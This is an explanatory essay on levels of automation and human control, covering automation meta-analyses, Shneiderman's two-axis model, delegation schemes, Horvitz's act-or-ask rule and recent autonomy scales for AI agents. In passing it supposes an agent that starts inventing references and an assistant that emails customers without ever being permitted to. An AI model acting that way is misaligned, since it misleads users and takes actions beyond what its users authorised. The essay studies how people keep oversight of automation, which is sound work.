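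But Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that operators recovered better after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions. Operators with the more automated aid had spent more time checking its diagnoses. They also had a fixed interval for the veto, which put them under different time pressure, and practice affected the results as well. The extra checking may have come mostly from the way the aid handled time, not from its level of automation.

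### What eighteen experiments add up to

With groups this small, chance can easily hide or exaggerate an effect. A 2014 meta-analysis therefore combined 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. It found that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarized this result as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

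The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
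| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

These numbers show only the direction of the benefit or harm, not its size. For example, the three aids in the life-support experiment form three pairs: analysis and advice, analysis and action, and advice and action. Students controlled the oxygen significantly worse after the action aid than after either of the others, so two pairs are in the predicted direction. The analysis and advice aids did not differ significantly, so that pair counts as a tie.

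The statistic, Kendall's tau, divides those two pairs by the square root of 3 × 2. The 3 is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and the 2 is the number that differ in their results:

2/√6 = .816

The experiment enters the average as −.816, which is negative because performance fell. The value would be the same whether the action group had let the oxygen drift for ten seconds or ten minutes longer than the others, as long as the difference was statistically significant. A correlation of −.34 therefore does not measure how much performance falls, and should not be read as a fall of 34 per cent.

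Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a large difference in a small experiment can still count as a tie. The averages may therefore understate some effects. They also give an experiment with a handful of participants the same weight as one with dozens.

The result for routine performance is the firmest: performance rose with the degree of automation in 12 of 16 experiments and fell in only one. Return-to-manual performance fell in five of nine. The test of the average effect on return-to-manual performance covered only effects in the predicted direction, and gave a probability of about .03 of seeing such a result by chance. A test for effects in either direction would give about .06, just above the usual limit of .05. The workload result was not within that limit even on the one-directional test.

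Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two. Automation can free a person's attention, and the effect on awareness may depend on where that attention goes. A spreadsheet user who doesn't have to colour cells might spend the time interpreting the sales figures or answering email.

The meta-analysis also proposed a boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that helps to choose an action. The idea is plausible because people tend to remember things they work out themselves better than things they read, and someone who has to choose the action also has to think about the state of the system. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with return-to-manual performance was much stronger, at −.90.

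But only two of those six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin. Their published values were −.816 and −1, which average about −.91. The average across all nine experiments that measured it is −.34, but without these two it is about −.17.

In the life-support experiment, which produced the −.816, performance suffered only when the aid carried out the actions as well as recommending them. Students with the advice aid recovered about as well as those with the analysis aid, even though advice is past the proposed boundary. This suggests that an assistant could recommend a formatting rule and leave users to apply it by hand. A designer who took the −.90 at face value might remove the recommendation to keep users able to do the work themselves.

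The meta-analysis also questioned the advice to choose a medium level, because every increase in automation seemed to carry some risk. Ranks are poor evidence for this, because they can show that performance tends to fall as automation rises, but not whether it falls steadily or drops once near the top.

### When a higher level still pays

Even if higher automation does make failures worse, a designer may still be right to choose it. The decision depends on how often failures happen and how much longer they take to repair. The average cost of a job is

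cost = routine time + probability of failure × extra repair time.

In an invented example, a user prepares a monthly sales report with an AI assistant. At a low level of automation, the assistant suggests each change and the user makes it. The report takes 20 minutes, plus another 10 if the assistant makes a mistake. At a high level, the assistant prepares the whole report and the user spends 5 minutes on it, but a mistake takes another 60 minutes to repair because the user first has to work out what the assistant did. If p is the probability of a mistake, the average times in minutes are 20 + 10p at the low level and 5 + 60p at the high level. The high level is therefore faster on average when p is below 0.30.

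| Probability of a mistake | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 0.30 | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 0.50 | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |

At a 5 per cent failure rate, the high level of automation is still much better overall, although each of its failures takes six times as long to repair. People can therefore sensibly adopt automation that leaves them worse prepared for a failure.

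If Bainbridge is right, repairs may not stay at 60 minutes, because users may pay less attention and lose practice as failures become rarer. In this example, the high level would still save time on average unless a repair took more than 310 minutes with mistakes in 5 per cent of reports, or more than 25 hours with mistakes in 1 per cent.

An average is a good guide only if the user can tolerate the bad cases. If the report is due in half an hour, a 60-minute repair means missing the deadline, however much time the assistant saved in earlier months. On an airliner, a failure may destroy the plane. The formula also assumes that users notice the mistakes. A wrong total that nobody spots adds no repair time, so it would count as a success under the formula, even though somebody may base a decision on it.

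### The dispute over experienced operators

All but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their own expertise. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis's conclusions might therefore hold for simple tasks that people can learn in a few hours, but not for complex professional work.

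These four experiments provide little support for the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance only in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots. Only Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested return-to-manual performance, and they found no significant effect among air traffic controllers. The return-to-manual average therefore includes no experiment in which experienced professionals recovered worse after using more automation.

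But a lack of significant results does not show that professionals are immune. One of the four experiments had six participants, and another had three at each level of automation. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 controllers, who tended to do better working manually than with an aid that had become unreliable. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .14), so the meta-analysis recorded a tie. In the pilots' experiment, the evidence for a trade-off comes from what happened when the advice was wrong, which the return-to-manual measure does not cover.

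Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt, more broadly, that any scale of levels can predict how people will behave in systems as complicated as a nuclear plant. They would rather build up knowledge from prototypes and realistic simulations. They recall a 2014 workshop on oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. That response is a complaint about the scales as design tools, which drilling engineers could find useless even if higher levels of automation did make failures worse.

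Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computerised procedure system assisted them at four degrees of automation, including a manual condition. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the meta-analysis had found that it fell on average. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

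Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the procedure system helping the crew kept working when a valve failed to close in the simulation. An aid for managing faults might well help people deal with a faulty valve, and a more automated aid might help them more. A test of the trade-off would have required the procedure system itself to break down or give bad advice.

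Either kind of failure could happen with the spreadsheet assistant. The feed that supplies the sales figures might stop updating while the assistant sorts and colours the old figures perfectly. Or the figures might be current and the assistant might sort one column without the others. Having the assistant check the date of the data would help with the stale feed but not with the bad sort. The nuclear experiment tested the first kind of failure, and the life-support experiment tested the second. Operators have to deal with both, so the nuclear result still matters to designers, even though it shows little about what happens when the aid is wrong.

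Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, for which operators judged how important various readings were for the state of the plant. A trained operator could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether the valve was open. The crews also answered at the end of each scenario, when they might have already worked out what had happened. It would have been better to ask them about the current state of the plant while the fault was developing.

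The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have found the benefit that makes up half of the trade-off. The operators' ratings of whether the automation put them out of the loop did fit the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because, although people often misjudge their own performance, the operators were experts on the task and the other measures of failure were weak.

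Eight crews were enough to detect the large rise in awareness, but may have been too few to detect a moderate loss in recovery. Each crew worked at all four degrees of automation, and every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so after the first one the crews had good reason to expect another. They also had no competing tasks, and clear displays may have kept them informed at every level.

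The experiment therefore undermines any claim that more automation always reduces awareness, but it doesn't refute the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard whether it applies to such settings as an open question. Accident records show that professionals can lose track of what automated systems are doing. The experiment with pilots shows that wrong recommendations can harm their decisions more than wrong information does. Neither the records nor the experiment shows that an expert's ability to take over gets steadily worse as the degree of automation rises.

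Researchers on both sides have since called for experiments with more realistic failures. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and classified 93 failures used in them. In 82 of these, the automation entered a mode that the driver did not expect or could not see. Only two studies used failures that arose from the system as a whole, which can happen, for example, when automation works as designed in conditions it was not designed for, or when it compensates for a faulty part and so hides the fault.

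Failures in experiments are often unrealistically timed too. Researchers usually spread them at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. At work, failures often have a pattern. People who use a spreadsheet assistant every week may learn that it goes wrong when a table has merged cells, and check those tables more carefully. An experiment with random failures would underestimate how well such users cope. Researchers would also learn little from it about how these users would handle a fault like the 747's failing engine, which the automation hid until the crew had almost no time left.

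## Whether more automation has to mean less control

The pilot of the 747 could have switched off the autopilot at any time while the engine was losing power, but didn't know there was a reason to. The autopilot was doing more and the pilot had less control, which is how many people expect automation to work. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) traces this expectation to the ten-level scale, on which a system can become more automated only if humans have less control. Shneiderman thinks the expectation is wrong, and admits that his own textbook repeated it.

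### The argument behind a single scale

The expectation rests on a short argument:

1. Authority over a task is a fixed quantity that the person and the machine divide between them.
2. The machine's share grows with the level of automation.
3. The person's share therefore shrinks as the level rises.

If h is the person's share of control and m is the machine's, then h + m = 1, so h must fall whenever m rises. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

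For a single decision, giving an assistant more authority generally leaves the user with less. If a spreadsheet assistant is allowed to colour column C without asking, the user no longer makes that decision. But over a whole task, handing some decisions to a machine can give people control of something they could not control well before. Someone who heats a room with a stove decides when to add every log, but may still end up too hot or too cold. With a thermostat, one of Shneiderman's examples, the same person makes no decisions about the burner but gets the temperature they want. Similarly, surgical robots can let surgeons make more precise incisions in places that are hard to reach.

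Automation can also leave the person and the system with less than full control between them. Shneiderman describes MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots had no training in overriding it. When the sensor failed, the system acted on false data and the pilots did not know what they were fighting, so neither had useful control of the aircraft.

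A higher level of automation may or may not give the machine a larger share of authority, depending on what the level measures. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) names three ways a system can become more automated. It can take on broader tasks (abstraction), such as "Get me to LAX on Monday" instead of a list of instructions about flights and hotels. It can act with less approval (authority). Or it can use more resources (aggregation), such as $5,000 of the company's credit instead of $100.

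Users can give software more abstract instructions without giving it more authority. With Miller's Playbook software, an operator could tell an uncrewed aircraft to carry out a whole mission or direct it from one waypoint to the next. The software did more of the work when it was given a whole mission, but its authority stayed largely the same, and the operator still reviewed the plan.

### Two axes instead of one

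Shneiderman replaces the single line with two axes, one for human control and one for computer automation. A designer can then aim for a lot of both. He applies the idea to devices that give pain medication to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total prevent an overdose. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose. It explains its limits, and a hospital control centre monitors it. |
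| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount. | The pump chooses doses by time of day, activity and readings from the body. |

Ben Shneiderman lists lifts and phone cameras as products that combine high automation with high control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure itself but shows a preview before the user takes the picture. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person's face to correct it.

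Shneiderman does not want every product to combine high automation with high human control. Airbags and pacemakers have to act too quickly for anyone to intervene, while people ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves. Human control can also be excessive. No pilot should want to engage reverse thrust in the air, so some aircraft allow it only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

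The two axes are still in use, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents separating automation from control as Shneiderman's key insight. But placing a product on them is a matter of judgement rather than measurement. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell-checker at low automation and low control, whereas Shneiderman gives spell checking as an example of automation that carefully preserves the user's control. Shneiderman acknowledges that objective measures of control and autonomy are lacking, and calls for them.

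The pain pumps show how much depends on that judgement. With the simple trigger, patients control the dose, its frequency and the total, within the limits. With the more automated pump, they still choose when to ask, but the machine sets the dose. Because patients have lost that decision, both designs can offer the same high control only if "control" means control over the pain. It is sensible for patients to care about that, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale grades who makes and approves a decision, while Shneiderman's best examples concern whether people get the result they want.

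### Designing how each side depends on the other

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who work on human-robot teams, think designers should focus less on dividing up the work and more on how person and machine depend on each other. In their method, coactive design, the designer breaks a job into subtasks and asks who could do each one, how reliably, and whether the other could help. A subtask that the machine can do alone might still go better if the person could step in partway through.

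To support this, person and machine must each be able to observe, predict and direct the other. For the spreadsheet assistant, that might mean:

| | What the user needs | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | To see which rows the assistant has read and what it is changing | To detect which cells the user is editing and which suggestions the user has rejected |
| Predict | To know that it will always ask before emailing anyone | To have a reliable rule for what the user wants done with blank cells |
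| Direct | To narrow the range or stop the work halfway | To be able to ask the user which of two customers with the same name an order belongs to |

The level of automation doesn't determine whether any of these needs is met. An assistant that edits without approval can show its progress and accept a new range while it works, and one that waits for approval may do neither. The needs also depend on each other. The 747's pilot could direct the autopilot but could not observe how hard it was working, so the ability to switch it off was of little use.

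Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", but his design principles cover much of the user's column. They include continuous display of the objects of interest, progress indicators and reversible actions. The practical disagreement is mostly about the assistant's column. A search-and-rescue robot may well need data on what its operator is doing, but many office workers would object to software that tracked their attention to cooperate with them.

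Coactive design also takes more work than picking a level of automation. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) notes that it requires data on what the person and the system can each do and on the planned flow of work. A designer of a general-purpose assistant has little of this data, because users bring their own tasks.

### What airlines did with levels

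The FAA's *OUFPMS Report* (2013), from a working group on how crews operate flight path systems, describes several airlines that first used a simple hierarchy of strictly defined levels to tell pilots how much automation to use. After using it in training and on flights, the airlines concluded that it assumed a linear order that did not exist, so they rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

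The problem is that pilots can select the features separately. An autopilot steers the aircraft, an autothrottle sets the engine power, a flight director shows the pilot where to steer, and a flight management system computes the route. If each were simply on or off, there would be 16 combinations, but a ladder that adds one feature at a time includes only five. It also doesn't show whether an aircraft with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off is more automated than one with the reverse.

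This matters most when something goes wrong. Some airlines told confused crews to turn everything off and fly manually until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this could be too simple, since it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the autothrottle on. Telling pilots to reduce the level of automation is poor advice if they need to take back one particular function.

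The group also found that crews with the same equipment could differ greatly in how well they controlled it. At one airline, air traffic controllers sometimes held an aircraft below its planned descent path and then released it. Crews could have overridden the computer to get back to the best path, but many didn't, at a significant cost to the airline. The airline's best crews intervened and switched between modes. Since the automation was the same, the difference probably came from what the crews knew and were willing to do. The airline responded by training pilots to intervene, without removing any automation.

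The findings on airline policies come mainly from interviews, and the group did not measure whether the new policies made flights safer. The findings are still good evidence that a single ladder of automation levels describes a cockpit badly. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* reports a similar problem in a nuclear simulator, where Jamieson and Skraaning could give a realistic scenario almost any classification, depending on how they counted the automation's activity.

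### Kaber's defence and Miller's objection

David Kaber, who had built the ten-level taxonomy with Endsley, defended levels of automation in a 2018 journal article published with replies from other researchers. He discussed criticisms of levels openly, and EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several of them, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question. He also accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results.

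According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued that levels are handy, that human factors researchers have nothing better to give designers, and that SAE's adoption of driving levels shows their usefulness. He wanted to refine them by describing each level's expected effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. A designer could then look up what the person was likely to lose at a given level instead of assuming it.

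Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts badly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They also point out that the SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how a car moves. When a car brakes by itself, the driver briefly loses some control, but the braking does not raise the car's SAE level.

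Their objections count more against using levels to predict behaviour than against using them to describe a design. By 2019 Kaber was recommending a more modest role for the original levels. Designers would use them early on to list feasible ways of dividing the work and project their effects, then bring in other methods, such as coactive design, as the details became clearer. This role is easier to defend, but it means designers must rely on those other methods to work out how much control the user has.

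According to Kaber's summary, Miller replied that dividing a complex relationship into discrete levels can reveal some causes and effects but loses details that designers need. For example, a user might tell an assistant to sort a table any way it likes but never to move the totals row. No single level describes this instruction, because the assistant can decide everything about the sort except where the totals row goes. A user who can set such limits has more control than one who can only choose between "ask me" and "don't ask me".

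Miller's 2005 scheme still uses categories, with seven grades of authority rather than a continuum. But it assigns a grade to each task separately, so a system doesn't need an overall level.

### Letting the user set the level

Miller and Parasuraman develop this into a theory of delegation in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks. The person changes this pattern as the work requires, which they call adaptable automation, whereas in adaptive automation the system changes it.

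Delegation depends on a shared breakdown of the job into tasks and subtasks, so that the person can hand over work at any level of detail. Miller and Parasuraman compare this to a sports team's playbook, in which a short call stands for a plan everyone knows. They describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

In Miller's 2005 scheme, the supervisor can give different authority for each subtask. The software might need approval to get an aircraft into the air, have full authority over flying it to the target, and only recommend how to photograph the target. A user could divide up a monthly sales report in the same way:

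| Subtask | Authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Import the new figures | Inform | The assistant imports them and reports afterwards |
| Correct suspicious quantities | Recommend | The assistant suggests corrections, and the user decides which to make and who makes them |
| Format the tables | Full | The assistant does it without reporting |
| Email the report to customers | Approval | The assistant prepares the email and waits |

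The remaining grades are override, where the assistant proceeds unless the user steps in; monitor, where the user does the work and the assistant offers criticism; and none.

Delegation lets users choose how much to control, which neither a fixed level nor a position on Shneiderman's axes captures. But they can't keep control over everything. Miller says a supervisor has to hand over some decisions to get any benefit from delegating. *Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) makes a similar point about understanding, that automation can't save people mental effort if they stay aware of everything it does and why.

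The user also has to know in advance where the risks are. Someone who gives full authority over formatting may not realise that it includes sorting, which is much riskier. Even the right to override may give the user little control. Miller warns that a person may not intervene in time, and that a late intervention can make a system unstable.

### A long job and a single word

Suppose an agent spends forty minutes matching a year of invoices to payments. It makes 300 changes in a copy of the workbook without asking about any of them. At the end, it lists each change with the old value, the reason and a button to reverse it. No change reaches the original workbook until the user accepts it.

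This is level 7 on the 1978 scale because the agent acts and then reports. The user would therefore have very little control under the fixed-quantity argument. The user decided almost nothing during those forty minutes, but can still reject any change or throw away the whole copy. Shneiderman could reasonably call this high automation with high control. Johnson and his colleagues would probably ask whether the user could also watch the work and redirect it after five minutes, instead of waiting for 300 changes based on a misunderstanding.

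Users control the result only if they can find the mistakes. At ten seconds per change, reviewing all 300 changes takes 50 minutes, longer than the agent took to make them. If three changes are wrong and the user checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 27 per cent. Reversing a change may also break later changes that depend on it.

Suppose an autocomplete changes "We will not ship on Friday" to "We will now ship on Friday" without telling the user. It has done almost no work, but because it acts without reporting, it belongs at level 8 or above on the 1978 scale, higher than the agent. The scale reflects the loss of control here only because the report is missing. Anyone who took "level" to mean the amount of work would put the autocomplete near the bottom and expect the user to have plenty of control.

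Shneiderman puts automation and user control on separate axes, so a tool such as autocomplete can be low on both. This separation may also explain the disagreement over whether spell-checkers reduce control, since one that underlines a word leaves the decision to the writer and one that silently replaces it does not. The writer can undo the replacement if they notice it before sending the message, but can only apologise once the recipient has read it.

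The agent does far more than the autocomplete but leaves its user with more control over the result. More automation doesn't have to mean less control, at least when comparing different designs. But the two systems also differ in notice and reversibility, so the comparison doesn't show that the amount of automation is harmless. An agent that made the same 300 changes in the live file, kept no record and emailed customers as it went would leave its user with less control than either system.

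The original argument still holds for individual steps. When a machine takes over a decision, the person by definition no longer makes it, however good the interface is. A veto or an undo button only lets the person respond to the machine's choice. Control over the outcome, however, can rise or fall, depending on whether the person can set the goal and its limits and notice a bad result in time to change it.

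How far correcting an automated system's actions afterwards can replace preventing harm beforehand depends on whether those actions are reversible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that act so fast that the market can become unstable before anyone reacts, which makes a trader's authority over them meaningless. Shneiderman notes that with adequate logs, market managers can often repair the damage afterwards. A dose of morphine can't be taken back, so a pain pump has to prevent overdoses.

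## Levels drawn up for generative assistants and agents

The designers of a generative assistant don't know what its next task will be. In the same text box, one user may ask it to explain a formula and another may ask it to delete every duplicate customer record. That makes it harder to decide in advance how much the assistant may do without asking than it is for a pain pump, which only delivers pain relief.

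Requests in ordinary language also leave many details unspecified. "Tidy up this table" might mean widening a column or removing fifty rows, and it's unclear whether the user wants to see the changes first. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study in which Shome and colleagues found that people hesitated over prompts because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

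An assistant can also change its level of automation during a job, for example by asking before it deletes duplicate rows but not before it reformats the rest. Several recent scales try to describe this kind of work, but a rule for choosing the level of each action existed long before them.

### Whether to act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed such a rule. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, was an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read the email the user had open. If the email seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

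LookOut first had to guess whether the user wanted an appointment. Horvitz trained a text classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. The rule then compares the average value of acting with the average value of doing nothing. If u stands for how good each outcome is for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

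value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

The two are equal at a threshold, p*. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and let H be the harm of acting when the user doesn't, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Then

p* = H / (H + B)

and the software should act only if p is above p*. If a needless action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.95.

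The software can also ask. Horvitz gives no numbers for the outcomes, so the ones below are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| LookOut asks | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Here H is 0.8 and B is 0.6, so if LookOut can't ask, it should act when p is above 0.57. Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the appointment and much better when the user doesn't, so allowing it replaces the single threshold with two. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.80, and act above 0.80.

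Suppose a colleague writes "Could we talk about the budget next week?" and the classifier estimates p at 0.6. Acting is worth 0.68 on average, doing nothing 0.64, and asking 0.83, so LookOut asks.

The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task. If that lowers the value of an unwanted action from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should act without asking only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.84. A larger screen lowers this threshold, because the window covers less of the user's work. Users could set the values of the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

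LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it couldn't find a date in the email, for example, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the user to pick a time. Horvitz preferred a smaller service done correctly to a bigger one that the user might have to undo.

LookOut offered one service, whereas an agent has many possible actions at every step, and several recent methods adapt the rule to that. In *Value of Information*, by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), an agent asks a question only if the answer should improve its decision enough to justify the user's effort. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to predict each option's chance of success, interaction burden and risk of a critical error. The options include gathering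 more evidence and handing over to a person. Even fairly accurate predictions can rank the options wrongly, because the differences between options are often small.

Horvitz's rule also doesn't take permission into account. Under it, an assistant that is nearly certain its user wants to email a customer would send the email, even if the user had never allowed it to send anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore requires authorization however large the expected benefit. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask for it but may not act.

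### Five roles for the user

Horvitz's rule applies to one action at a time, while Feng and colleagues describe how a user and an agent share a whole job. They define five levels and name each after the user's role.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | Required controls | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with the agent helping on request | User manages the plan, and invokes or approves each of the agent's actions | Where does long-term planning end? How can the agent help without making choices that depend on the user's preferences? |
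| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both | Either can hand control to the other, and both can see progress | Which tasks should go to the user? How should the agent respond to a takeover? |
| 3. Consultant | Mostly the agent | Mostly the agent | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond approving or rejecting | When should the agent consult the user? What if one change forces many others? |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | Which actions are consequential? How can designers prevent careless approvals? |
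| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | An emergency off switch | What should the user be able to monitor? What happens after the switch is used? |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, in which a user wants help finding out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

At level 1, the user decides to search for reports first and look at data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions once the user starts analysing a dataset.

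At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. In a research project, for example, the user has the agent read the reports but handles the hypotheses and data analysis personally. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part of the work.

At level 3, the agent also drafts a plan, but the user comments on it instead of editing it. The user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent removes the analysis step. As it works, the agent asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its sources look reliable.

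At level 4, the agent shows the user its plan only to inform them. It chooses the datasets itself, ignores articles it can't open, and contacts the user when it needs a password. It also picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the report should contain.

At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, with code and charts. The user can read its activity log but can control it only by shutting it down. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed test environments and for material so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

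The largest loss of control may come between levels 2 and 3, because a consultant can't freely edit the agent's work and may have no way to take over directly. If the agent's report gives a figure for the wrong year, a collaborator can type in the right one, but a consultant has to pause the agent, describe the mistake and wait for a new version, which might fix the figure but spoil the paragraph around it. Correction depends on how well the agent follows instructions, and an agent that has misunderstood the user may do so again. A designer could avoid this by letting the agent lead while the user can still edit its document, a feature Feng and colleagues list under level 2.

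Level 4 has a different weakness, which is that users may approve actions carelessly. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval to do so. If the user approves with one careless click, the two agents carry much the same risk, although they are at different levels.

A risk assessment therefore needs to consider more than the level. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, treat levels 1 and 2 as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. But they also score each agent on twelve dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data is, and a single high score puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent that makes irreversible payments is high-risk under this framework even if its user is an operator who approves every payment.

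### Where the scales disagree

The best-known earlier scale for AI models is in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023). Its six levels are named after the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people, and it matches each level of autonomy to the capability that would make it practical. Its example of the top level was an autonomous personal assistant, which it listed as "not yet unlocked".

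Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026), which is for managers deciding how to organise work, describes four patterns, again named after the person's role. An author does the work and asks AI for a sentence or a line of code. An editor states the aim, then revises and approves the AI's draft. A director writes a specification and hands over a whole task. An orchestrator designs a system in which several agents work in parallel and refer exceptions to a person. Microsoft's programming examples are GitHub Copilot's line completions for the author pattern and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the director pattern.

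The table compares these scales with the 1978 one. An asterisk marks a loose match, and a dash means the scale has no equivalent.

| How the work goes | 1978 scale | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person works without AI, for example in a plain text editor | 1 | – | 0, no AI | – |
| The assistant helps with small pieces on request | 2 to 5 | 1, operator | 1, tool | Author |
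| The assistant drafts a larger piece for the user to edit and approve | 5 | 1 or 2* | 2, consultant | Editor |
| User and agent share the planning and the work | – | 2, collaborator | 3, collaborator | – |
| The agent leads and consults the user on preferences | – | 3, consultant | 4, expert | Director* |
| The agent stops only for obstacles and consequential actions | 5 for those actions, 7 or higher for the rest* | 4, approver | 4 or 5* | Director |
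| Several agents work at once and one person handles exceptions | – | 4 for each agent* | – | Orchestrator |
| The agent finishes alone, and the user can only watch or shut it down | 7 to 9* | 5, observer | 5, agent* | – |

"Consultant" refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scale, where the AI speaks when the user calls on it, but to the user in Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent calls on the user. A company that bans AI "above consultant level" would therefore have to specify which scale it is using.

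Users approve an agent's actions at more than one level of automation. An operator approves every action the agent proposes, while an approver is asked only about consequential ones. The 1978 scale describes single decisions and puts each of these requests at level 5, so it doesn't distinguish a user who is asked to approve all forty of an agent's actions from one who is asked to approve two.

The two scales define their top levels differently. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous agent to know when to consult people, whereas Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has no means of consulting its user. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that stopped to ask even a good question would be at level 4.

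Microsoft's patterns depend largely on how much work a person signs off at a time: a line, a feature, a task or a whole backlog. They account for the size of the job, which the 1978 scale leaves out, but include little about what the person can do while the agent is working. Two directors might hand over identical tasks, yet one could redirect the agent at any moment while the other couldn't reach it until it had finished.

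### How far autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their research example supports this as a thought experiment in which the agent changes only in how it involves the user. Products such as Claude Code give better evidence. With a few key presses, a programmer can switch Claude Code from asking before most actions to running nearly all of them without asking, and the model stays the same.

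Designers can choose the levels at either end of the scale for any agent, because any agent can follow a rule to ask before every action or never to ask. The middle levels require judgement. A level 3 agent has to identify when the user's opinion would help, and a level 4 agent has to recognise a consequential action that nobody listed in advance. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent would do either.

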